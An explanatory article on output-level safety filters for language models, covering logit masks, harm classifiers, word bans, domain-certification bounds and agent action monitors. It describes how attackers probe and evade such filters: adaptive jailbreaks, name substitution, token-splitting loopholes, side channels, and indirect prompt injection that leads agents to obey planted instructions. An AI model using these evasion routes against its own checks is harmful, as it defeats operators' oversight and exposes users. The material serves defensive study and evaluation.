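# Output-level safety enforcement against adversaries who know the mechanism

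## What is output-level safety enforcement, and what can an attacker know about it?

Output-level safety enforcement uses a separate program to control a language model's output while the model is running. The developer does not change the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). The program may block certain words while the model generates an answer, or it may score the text and, depending on the score, stop it before it reaches the user. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run such programs in the services they use to sell access to language models.

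Some users try to get around a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets the model to produce output its developer forbids. They can learn about the safeguards from papers that developers publish and from each answer that gets blocked.

As a harmless example, suppose an operator, the company that runs a chatbot, wants the chatbot never to name the city of Paris.

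### One request, step by step

A user types "What is the capital of France?" The service may check this prompt before the model processes it. Google's documentation page *Safety and content filters* lists the codes that a customer receives when a prompt fails. Such checks act on the input, so they are not part of output-level enforcement, though a service can run both. The model then receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

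For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. A token i with logit zᵢ gets

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Say that the answer so far reads "The capital of France is" and that only three tokens have any real chance: "Paris" with a logit of 5, "a" with 3 and "Lyon" with 1. Their probabilities come to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The service draws one token at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw yields a token that marks the end.

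A logit mask acts after the model scores the candidate tokens and before one is drawn. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, used there to keep generated code valid. At each step, a program checks every candidate token against the text so far and sets the probability of any that would break the rule to zero. With "Paris" masked, the model draws "a" about 88% of the time and "Lyon" the rest. When it draws "Lyon", the user gets a fluent but false sentence, with no sign that anything intervened.

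An output classifier is a trained model that runs after text is sampled and scores an answer for harm from its text alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the classifier gives a new score at each token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once the score passes a threshold, the service stops the stream, but it cannot take back the text it has already sent.

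How much text has already reached the user when a filter acts depends on whether the system checks text before or after sending it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* offers both options. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, checks it, and then releases it. In asynchronous mode, it sends tokens immediately and checks them afterward, with a guarantee that the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. By then "Paris" would already be on the screen, and the customer's application would have to erase it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a guardrail that applies its rule before each chunk leaves the server, so the chunk that would complete a forbidden phrase never reaches the user. The paper places this guardrail in an older line of work on security automata, which monitor a running program and halt it before a forbidden action.

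Other designs hold the output back until the check is complete. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes one in which the service either replaces blocked text with a fixed refusal or ends the response. Google's filters empty the content field of a blocked response.

An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Suppose a user writes "Here are two cities, Paris and Lyon. Which is the capital?" and the model replies "The first one." An output classifier would find nothing to flag in that reply, which identifies Paris only when read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited this gap in Anthropic's earlier system by getting models to replace sensitive chemical names with innocent ones. The replacement system scores the exchange in batches of tokens during generation.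 To save computation, its final version first runs a linear probe, a very small classifier, on internal values that the guarded model already computes. It then sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

Output-level enforcement differs from training a model to refuse. Refusal training changes the weights so that a refusal becomes the probable continuation of a bad request. The model produces that refusal as ordinary text, whereas a classifier's intervention arrives as a special stop signal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, lists the two separately. A filter leaves the weights unchanged. Google describes its own filter as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a block sends no feedback to the model.

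Because the filter is separate from the model, a prompt that overcomes the model's training does not automatically overcome the filter. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each response for a fixed set of secret values, and none leaked in 15,000 attacks. This task was easy because the operator could list every forbidden string in advance. A classifier that scores meaning is more exposed. The attacker cannot send it input directly but can use the prompt to influence the text it scores.

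### The policy and the filter

A policy is the rule that says which outputs are forbidden. A filter is the program that passes or blocks an output according to that rule. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write the ideal filter as a function. Let P be the set of permitted strings and x the model's output. Then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise

where x′ is some permitted string such as "I am unable to answer".

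Applying the formula requires knowing whether x is in P, but a real filter has only a test, which may be wrong. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore defines the policy and the test separately. The policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. The test, called a guard, is a computable function F(u, w) of the prompt u and the output w. F equals 1 when the guard blocks the output and 0 when the guard passes it, and the definition doesn't require F to agree with B.

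The wish about Paris could become a literal rule, which forbids any answer that contains the string "Paris". It could also become a meaning rule, which forbids any answer from which the user learns that the city is Paris, however the answer is worded. Glukhov and colleagues call the first kind of constraint syntactic and the second semantic. The meaning rule has to forbid pairs of prompt and answer rather than answers alone, because "The first one" can reveal the city after one prompt but is harmless after nearly every other.

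How precise a policy is and how reliably a mechanism enforces it are separate matters. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) grades policies from strict to fuzzy and mechanisms from hard to soft. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, while soft ones depend on a trained model and have no guarantees. An operator could use a classifier to enforce the literal rule, but that would be a soft mechanism for a strict policy, and a poor choice when a string search would do.

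Whatever the mechanism, it can go wrong in two directions:

- A false refusal is the blocking of an answer that the policy permits.
- A missed harm is the release of an answer that the policy forbids.

Both kinds of mistake depend on the policy as well as the program. A filter that searches for the string "Paris" makes no mistakes under the literal rule but makes both kinds under the meaning rule. It blocks a summary of the *Iliad*, in which Paris is a Trojan prince, and passes an answer that gives the city's Italian name, Parigi. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

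An operator who sets a stricter classifier threshold misses less harmful content but wrongly refuses more requests. Google leaves much of this choice to its customers, who can block content with a harm rating of low or above, medium or above, or high only. For recent models, these adjustable filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues later reported that their system flagged 0.05% of queries. The later figure includes correctly flagged queries, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic. It doesn't measure how much harmful content the system missed.

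Harmful text can also reach the user when the classifier correctly flags it. *Language Model Security Modules* distinguishes whether the system applies the operator's policy correctly from whether the policy identifies the behaviour it is meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues found a failure to apply the policy correctly during testing. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. The classifier had in fact flagged the content, but a flaw in the surrounding software still delivered up to 128 more tokens.

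### What an attacker can know

An attacker's knowledge of a filter comes in several kinds. The table takes a classifier that enforces the meaning rule about Paris.

| What the attacker knows | In the Paris case | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists | Answers about France sometimes break off | Documentation, or the first refusal |
| Its design | A classifier scores prompt and answer together, during generation | Published papers, technical guides |
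| Its decisions | This answer passed and that one did not | Any use of the service |
| Its scores | An answer got 0.7 where the threshold is 0.8 | Some programming interfaces |
| Its weights | A full copy, to test in private | Open release, leak or theft |

An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A patient user can collect thousands of decisions without knowing the design, while someone who has read the research papers can know the design without having sent a query. Published descriptions may also be incomplete. Sharma and colleagues describe their architecture and training at length but omit certain details for security. People have long disputed whether such omissions help. Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is known, supports openness.

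A filter's decisions are the hardest thing to hide, because honest customers need to know when an answer has been refused. Services differ in what else they reveal. Anthropic's interface reports that an answer was blocked and which policy category was behind the block. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a severity rating for each category, on a four-level scale, and a record of whether the filter acted. Customers can get these ratings even for filters they have set not to block. Google returns numerical scores, and one sample response in its documentation shows a blocked answer with a probability score of 0.954 for dangerous content. All of this goes to the programmer who calls the service, while a member of the public using that programmer's chatbot may see only an apology. When an answer is streamed, the place where it stops also hints at what set off the filter.

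Security research mostly uses coarser categories for attackers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, classifies attackers as black-box if they can only send prompts and observe responses, including refusals, and as white-box if they have full access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), on image classifiers, further divides black-box attackers by whether they receive output probabilities or only the predicted class. That distinction matters for filters too. It also matters which component the attacker can access, which the black-box and white-box labels don't specify. A person may have the filter's weights but not the model's, or the reverse. Someone with the model's weights can run it without the filter,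 so output-level enforcement protects only a model that the operator keeps on its own machines.

An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to a particular defence and may try repeatedly. This requires some knowledge of the defence, but far less than white-box access. The black-box attackers in *SoK*, for example, revise their prompts in response to each refusal.

### Attempts as a separate resource

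Two attackers with the same knowledge may be allowed very different numbers of tries. Repeating a prompt helps partly because generation is random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a jailbreak has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 tries. A string search always returns the same result for the same text, so resending a prompt helps against it only if the answer changes.

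An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge with more attempts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many more were needed against an image classifier. The attacks altered pictures very slightly until the classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance. When the attacker could see the probabilities for all classes, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and success fell to 93.6%. With the label alone, the attack took 2.7 million queries, and 90% still succeeded. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a rate the paper quotes from one commercial image-checking service, the attack would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with the label alone. Hiding the probabilities made the attack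 over 200 times more expensive but did not prevent it. The figures do not carry over to language models, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but cannot do that to a word.

Operators can limit how many attempts an attacker makes by restricting the rate of queries, closing accounts and charging for use. Microsoft, for example, bills customers for the tokens generated before a filter cuts an answer off. An attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals that an attacker achieves, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attacker spent. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work against their final system. Reporting both figures helps distinguish a script that sends thousands of variants from a specialist who spends a week on one.

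## When can a rule on outputs be enforced exactly?

Extra attempts don't help an attacker against a filter that makes no mistakes. An operator can build such a filter when an ordinary program can check the rule from the output alone. The literal rule about Paris meets this condition, but the meaning rule does not, and no exact filter can exist for some rules about meaning.

Much of the work on exact enforcement comes from programmers who wanted language models to produce valid code or data, with no attacker in mind. The guarantees also hold against attackers because they do not depend on what the user types.

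### Masking one token at a time

Maninger and colleagues use the name "completion engine" for the program that checks candidate tokens for a logit mask. For every token v it sets a value m(v), which is 1 if the text with v added is still a valid beginning of a permitted answer and 0 if not. The service multiplies the model's probability p(v) for each token by m(v), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

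p′(v) = p(v)m(v) / Σᵤ p(u)m(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the same operation in terms of logits. They add zero to the logit of a permitted token and minus infinity to the logit of any other, and the softmax then gives the blocked tokens a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose a user asks the chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is, and the answer so far reads "The Eiffel Tower is in". Only three tokens have a real chance of coming next, and the operator's literal rule blocks one of them.

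| Next token | Model's probability p | Mask m | Probability after masking p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "the", which leads to "the French capital" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Lyon" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.4, so the service divides 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Three users in four now read that the tower is in the French capital, and the fourth gets a false answer. The string "Paris" never appears, so the literal rule holds, but those three users still learn which city it is.

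Alpay and Senturk give a short proof that the literal rule holds, which applies to any rule of this kind. The mask allows a token only if the model can still complete the resulting text into a permitted answer, and it allows the end token only if the text is already a permitted answer. Every finished answer is therefore permitted. The proof doesn't depend on the prompt, the model's weights or the secrecy of the rule, so an attacker who has the rule, the engine's code and a copy of the weights still cannot get the service to finish an answer outside the permitted set.

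*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee to what the decoder can emit, so it does not cover what the text means or whether generation ends. If the service cuts an answer off at a length limit, the user may get only part of a valid answer. A partial answer still satisfies a ban on a string, because any part of a text without "Paris" also lacks "Paris", but it violates a rule that requires a complete data record.

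Exact enforcement works best where the rule captures most of what the operator wants. Maninger and colleagues translated the published specifications of web services into masks, then had models write requests to those services. Illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero. On the main set of 395 tasks, the share of fully correct requests also rose by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the request the prompt supplied. Some requests were still incorrect, because a legal request can be wrong for the task.

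Masking reduces output quality somewhat. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far the mask shifts a model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At a single step, the divergence equals −log α, where α is the combined probability of the permitted tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, α is 0.4 and the shift is 0.92, using natural logarithms. If α were 0.01, the shift would be 4.6. The shifts add up over an answer, so a mask that removes likely tokens at many steps can produce strange text.

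Enforcement also takes computing time, and the amount depends on how the operator writes the rule. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars, or sets of rules for building strings, that permit exactly the same texts and so produce the same mask at every step. The engine's work per token stays constant with one grammar, but with the other, an engine that tracks every way of parsing the text adds t(t − 1)/2 new alternatives at token t, or 499,500 at the thousandth token.

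All of this assumes that the operator writes the rule. Some services let customers supply the output format and thereby control the mask, and researchers have used that control against models' safety training.

### Why the rule must apply to text and not to tokens

A mask acts on tokens, but the operator's rule concerns text, and many token sequences can produce the same text. "Paris" has four gaps between its letters, and each may be a token boundary. The word can therefore be split in up to 2⁴ = 16 ways, from a single token to five separate letters, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 token sequences for "Hello, world", and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

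A mask that blocks only the single token "Paris" therefore leaves up to 15 other ways to split the same word into tokens. Without the mask, a model rarely uses them, because nearly all the probability is on the standard split. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.98, the fragment "Par" has 0.01, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.01. Removing "Paris" and rescaling raises "Par" to 0.5, and the model may well complete the word with its next token, even when no attacker is involved.

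Blocking the fragments as well causes the opposite problem. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokeniser may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first piece also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem from having two language models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. One method masked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, throughout the answer. It removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. However, one card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", and its mask removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the word for "width".

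A ban on a string can be enforced exactly by decoding the tokens into text and checking the text. An engine can block any token that would complete the banned string, however the model has split it. But this can leave the model partway through a word it can't finish. If it has written "Par" and the engine blocks "is", it has to continue with something else. A program can avoid this by going back to the token where the banned word began and choosing a different one. Candussio and colleagues did this in their second method, which let the model finish each word freely and then compared its stem with the forbidden stems. Going back only works on text the user has not yet seen, so the service must hold back a little of the output.

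Paech and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task unrelated to safety, removing overused phrases from stories. They drew up lists of up to 8,000 phrases and generated 1,000 texts for each condition with Google's Gemma 3 12B model. With token bans, writing quality fell to 28 points out of 100 on the longest list, and the texts were full of repetition and spelling errors. Their own program, which lets a whole phrase appear and then backtracks, removed all the listed phrases and left quality slightly above that of the unmodified model. However, it reduced the output rate by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

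An operator could not use that program unchanged against an attacker. When it goes back, it multiplies the probability of the offending token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength, this divides the probability by ten billion. At lower strengths, a phrase still gets through if the model gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives. Paech and colleagues intend this, so that a user who asks for an essay about tapestries can get one. If the same token comes up again after the penalty, the program ignores the violation to avoid an endless loop. A security filter would have to block the phrase in both cases.

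### What a ban on words achieves

Even a perfectly enforced ban on words may do little to block the meaning it targets. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sampling 25 continuations of each of 100,000 sentence openings. A word filter set the probability of every entry on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero, and a separate classifier scored the results. When the opening was itself toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 88% without the filter to 81% with it. For other openings, it fell from 48% to 43%. The study acknowledges that the classifier may have relied too heavily on offensive words. That bias should have made the filter look more effective than it was.

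A later test found a larger effect and a larger downside. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 7B on prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic replies. Its main method uses the model's internal numerical values to steer it away from toxic text. Adding a ban on 403 words cut the worst toxicity score in 25 tries, averaged across prompts, from 0.426 to 0.178. It also made the replies much less natural, raising perplexity, a measure of how improbable a larger model rates the text, from 7.2 to 19.7. Because the ban was added to another method, the experiment does not show what the ban would have achieved alone.

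The Taboo study comes closer to the Paris problem, because it measured whether readers still got the message. Without any restriction, Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for only 34% of the cards. A prompt that listed the forbidden words raised this to 91%, and the two masking methods raised it to 98.5% and 96%. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the masks did not cover. Candussio and colleagues then asked eight people to guess the target words from descriptions by several models. They guessed correctly from 38% of the descriptions written under a hard ban and 23% of those written under an instruction alone, so the stricter method did not hide the meaning better. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the ban pushes a model toward precise paraphrases, whereas an instructed model becomes vague. However, the sample was small, and some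 of the gap could also come from descriptions that gave the target away. People guessed correctly from 85% of the descriptions that other people had written with care, so current models could presumably convey far more under a ban than these two small ones did.

Copied text raises the same difficulty as offensive text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a decoder that blocks any token that would complete a sequence from the model's training data. It stores the sequences compactly in a Bloom filter, a data structure that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. The decoder may therefore block some tokens needlessly, but it never outputs a listed sequence. This does not ensure privacy, because a person's address with one comma changed no longer matches the listed sequence but still reveals the address.

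An operator can add synonyms, translations and misspellings to the list, and each addition is enforced exactly. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or related forms of a word, even without an adversary prompting them to. Word bans suit secrets with few usable forms, such as a password.

### Lists of approved answers

An operator can list everything the model may write, rather than what it may not. A bank's staff might approve 200 replies and have the model choose among them. The service can enforce this with a mask that, at each step, allows only tokens that keep the text identical to the start of an approved reply. It can also have the model return a number and let ordinary code look up the reply, so the user never sees text the model wrote. In both versions, the guarantee holds even if an adversary knows the whole system,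 because a prompt can only change which approved reply appears.

The two versions differ in how closely they follow the model's probabilities. Alpay and Senturk give an example with two permitted strings, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it continues to "ba" with probability 0.01 and then stops. The two complete answers thus have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.004, so sampling in proportion to these probabilities would produce "ba" about 6% of the time. A token mask produces it 40% of the time, because the mask does not account for how improbable the rest of the string is. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a similar case with 17 permitted strings that are equally probable under the model. Masking produces one of them half the time, because it is the only one that begins with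 a zero. With a short list, an operator can avoid this distortion by having the model score each complete answer.

If every answer on a list is safe after every possible question, a wrong choice from the list lowers quality but doesn't break the rule. That condition is hard to meet. For example, "Yes" breaks the meaning rule about Paris if the user has just asked whether the capital of France is the city with the Eiffel Tower. A choice among N answers can also carry up to log₂ N bits of information, regardless of their content. For the bank's 200 replies, that is 7.6 bits per turn. A list keeps long harmful texts out of any single reply, but someone who can ask many questions can still extract a short secret. The operator therefore has to deny the model access to any short secret it must not reveal.

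### A limit that holds for every prompt

A list is too rigid for a chatbot that has to answer open-ended questions in a field such as medicine. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It sets an upper limit on the probability that the system gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever prompt an attacker writes.

The method adds a second, much smaller language model, the guide, whose training data comes only from the permitted field. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot manipulate it directly. The system answers a prompt x as follows:

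1. The main model writes a complete candidate answer y, of N tokens. Its probability of writing y after this prompt is L(y|x).
2. The guide computes G(y), the probability that it would have written y with no prompt at all.
3. The service releases y if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most k·N, where k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
4. If the ratio is higher, the service discards y and starts again. After T failed rounds it declines to answer.

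Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system gives the answer y. Then for every prompt x

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(k·N) · T · G(y)

The proof is short. If the answer y fails the test in step 3, the system never releases it, so M(y|x) is zero. If y passes, the test guarantees that L(y|x) is at most 2^(k·N) · G(y). The model writes y in any one round with probability L(y|x), and there are at most T rounds, so M(y|x) is at most T · 2^(k·N) · G(y). This limit does not depend on the prompt, so nothing the attacker types can raise it.

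If the guide gives a 20-token off-topic answer an average probability of 1/64 per token, G(y) is 2⁻¹²⁰. With k = 4 and T = 4, the limit is 2⁸⁰ · 4 · 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻³⁸, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹². An attacker who makes a million attempts has a chance of at most about 4 in a million of seeing that answer. For an on-topic answer of the same length, with an average probability of 1/8 per token, the limit is 2²², which is greater than 1 and so does not restrict the answer.

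A jailbreak normally works by making the model more likely to write the forbidden answer. Under this test, that raises L(y|x), and once the ratio passes the threshold, the service always discards the answer. The best an attacker can do is find a prompt that brings the probability just up to the limit. Emde and colleagues note that an attacker might instead try to get the model to write text that the guide rates highly, but they expect this to be difficult without access to the guide's scores. An attacker with those scores would still face the limit for each answer.

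Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. They chose k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic test answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three fields. The medical system paired a main model of 8 billion parameters with a guide of 184 million, so checking an answer added little to the computation needed to write it. Repeated sampling can add more computation, and the operator must train a guide for each field.

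The bigger drawback is that the system also rejects good answers. To hold every off-topic answer in the medical test set to a limit of 10⁻⁵, it had to reject 15% of them. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research, the main model scored 73.4% without the restriction. When only answers that the system would release were counted, it scored 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues estimate that a service with ten requests a second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year. At that limit, a medical chatbot would lose much of its usefulness.

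A more basic problem with applying the limit to real attacks is that it covers one exact wording, and an attacker seldom cares which wording they get. To bound the chance of any forbidden answer, the operator has to add up the limits for all of them. With the settings above, the total for all forbidden answers of 20 tokens is 2⁸² times the combined probability that the guide gives them. This total is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the guide gives the entire set a probability of less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable because nobody can list or precisely describe the forbidden set, so they use the worst case in a finite test set instead.

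The guide also checks only topic, not truth or harm, so a medical chatbot with this protection is unlikely to explain tax fraud but may still recommend a dangerous dose. "Once a year" is a good answer when the question is how often to file a tax return, but not when it is how often to shower, and a guide for tax advice gets the same three words as input in both cases. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often cannot tell a statement from its opposite.

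### Rules on what an agent may do

A model acting as an agent writes text and also calls tools, which are programs that send mail, change files or move money. A tool call has a fixed form, with a name and arguments, so ordinary code can check it exactly even where no code can assess the prose around it. The attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

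Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the idea of checking actions to the reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 US Air Force study. A reference monitor is a program that must check every access to a system, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. They also compare prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which an attacker types commands into a form that expects a name. Programmers dealt with that attack by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. Language has no comparable grammar to separate instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

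The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It uses two models: a privileged model that turns the user's request into a short Python program, and a quarantined model that handles the untrusted material and has no access to tools (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the security policy before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

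Suppose a user asks the agent to send a sales report to the address in a colleague's note. The privileged model writes a program to open the note, extract the address and send the report, without reading the note itself. The quarantined model then reads the note and returns an address, which the interpreter labels as coming from the note. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows sending the report to that address. If an attacker has added an order to delete files, it has no effect because the program has no step that deletes files. If the attacker has replaced the address with their own, the policy check can stop the email. Neither safeguard depends on whether the attacker fooled the quarantined model.

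Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks with 629 security tests. The system completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and no injection of the kinds the design covers succeeded. It used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Those attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the defence. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such tools, tested a similar system, Progent, against an attacker who knows its design. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them after reading the results of earlier calls. The adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that the user had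 already approved. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking tasks | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack messaging tasks | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
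| User's tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Knowing the design gave the attacker no overall advantage. This is weak evidence for the defence because the adaptive attack may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. They tried one template on eight user tasks in each of three categories. The office tasks don't test Progent, since the agent ignored the planted instructions there even without it. With the defence in place, the agent also completed far fewer of its users' tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls per task. They did not try an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules allow, which they name as the next experiment.

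Permitted actions are a weak point of the approach, because a checker that approves each action separately can miss what the pattern of actions reveals. If an assistant may accept or decline invitations but not share its owner's calendar, its choice still shows whether the owner is free. Security researchers call such a leak a side channel. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. In one, the attacker learns something from whether the program stops with an error.

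The rules also depend on correct labels. CaMeL and similar systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a paragraph from a hostile web page gives that paragraph the user's authority. Some tasks make the separation impossible because untrusted text has to determine the action, as when a user asks the agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Current systems ask the user to confirm such actions, but people who see many of these requests tend to approve them without reading them.

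Action rules do not cover harm done by text alone. A planted instruction that makes the agent write a misleading summary triggers no forbidden tool call, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this case. The same gap exists when the user is the attacker. Someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions wants only the answer, so the monitor has no action to check.

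## How do classifiers judge meaning, and how well do they hold up?

To enforce a rule about meaning, developers train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text. Unlike a mask, the classifier comes with no proof that it enforces the rule. Developers test it by having people attack it, and the result covers only the attacks those people tried.

Anthropic has published one of the fullest records of such tests, for its Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 and their replacement of 2026.

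### From written rules to training examples

The system starts from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English that describes what the classifiers should block and pass. Sharma and colleagues print the one they wrote for chemical weapons. Its harmful half covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its harmless half includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of baking. Counterfeiting money and insider trading also count as harmless here, because this classifier enforces only a policy on chemical weapons.

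Language models then turn the rules into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
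5. The developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

When the rules change, the developers can rerun the process without collecting new examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection. They also say the harmless half of the constitution is essential for limiting false refusals.

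In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a different kind of classifier that reasons from a written policy each time it runs, so an operator can change its rules without retraining it. However, OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

### A score at every token

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier is a language model with a value head, a small added layer that produces one number at each token. The classifier converts each number into a probability, its harm score for the complete answer.

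Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are. For an answer of T tokens the loss is

L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ)

where the sum runs over all T tokens. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the score after t tokens. The function ℓ is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 on a harmful answer costs 0.11, while a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

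The total loss includes every token, even those that come before any harm. Suppose two training answers both begin "First rinse the flask with water", but one goes on to purify a restricted chemical and the other explains how to put the flask away. The classifier minimizes its total loss over the shared opening by scoring it 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

Training also has to reflect the fact that a stop is final. If the scores run 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the service stops at the second token, and the later fall to 0.2 makes no difference. What counts is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because each update then acts through a single token. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the individual scores and moved gradually to the maximum:

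pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the value head's score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The developers choose the threshold afterwards. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the output classifier and one for a companion classifier that checks prompts. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false refusals. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs.

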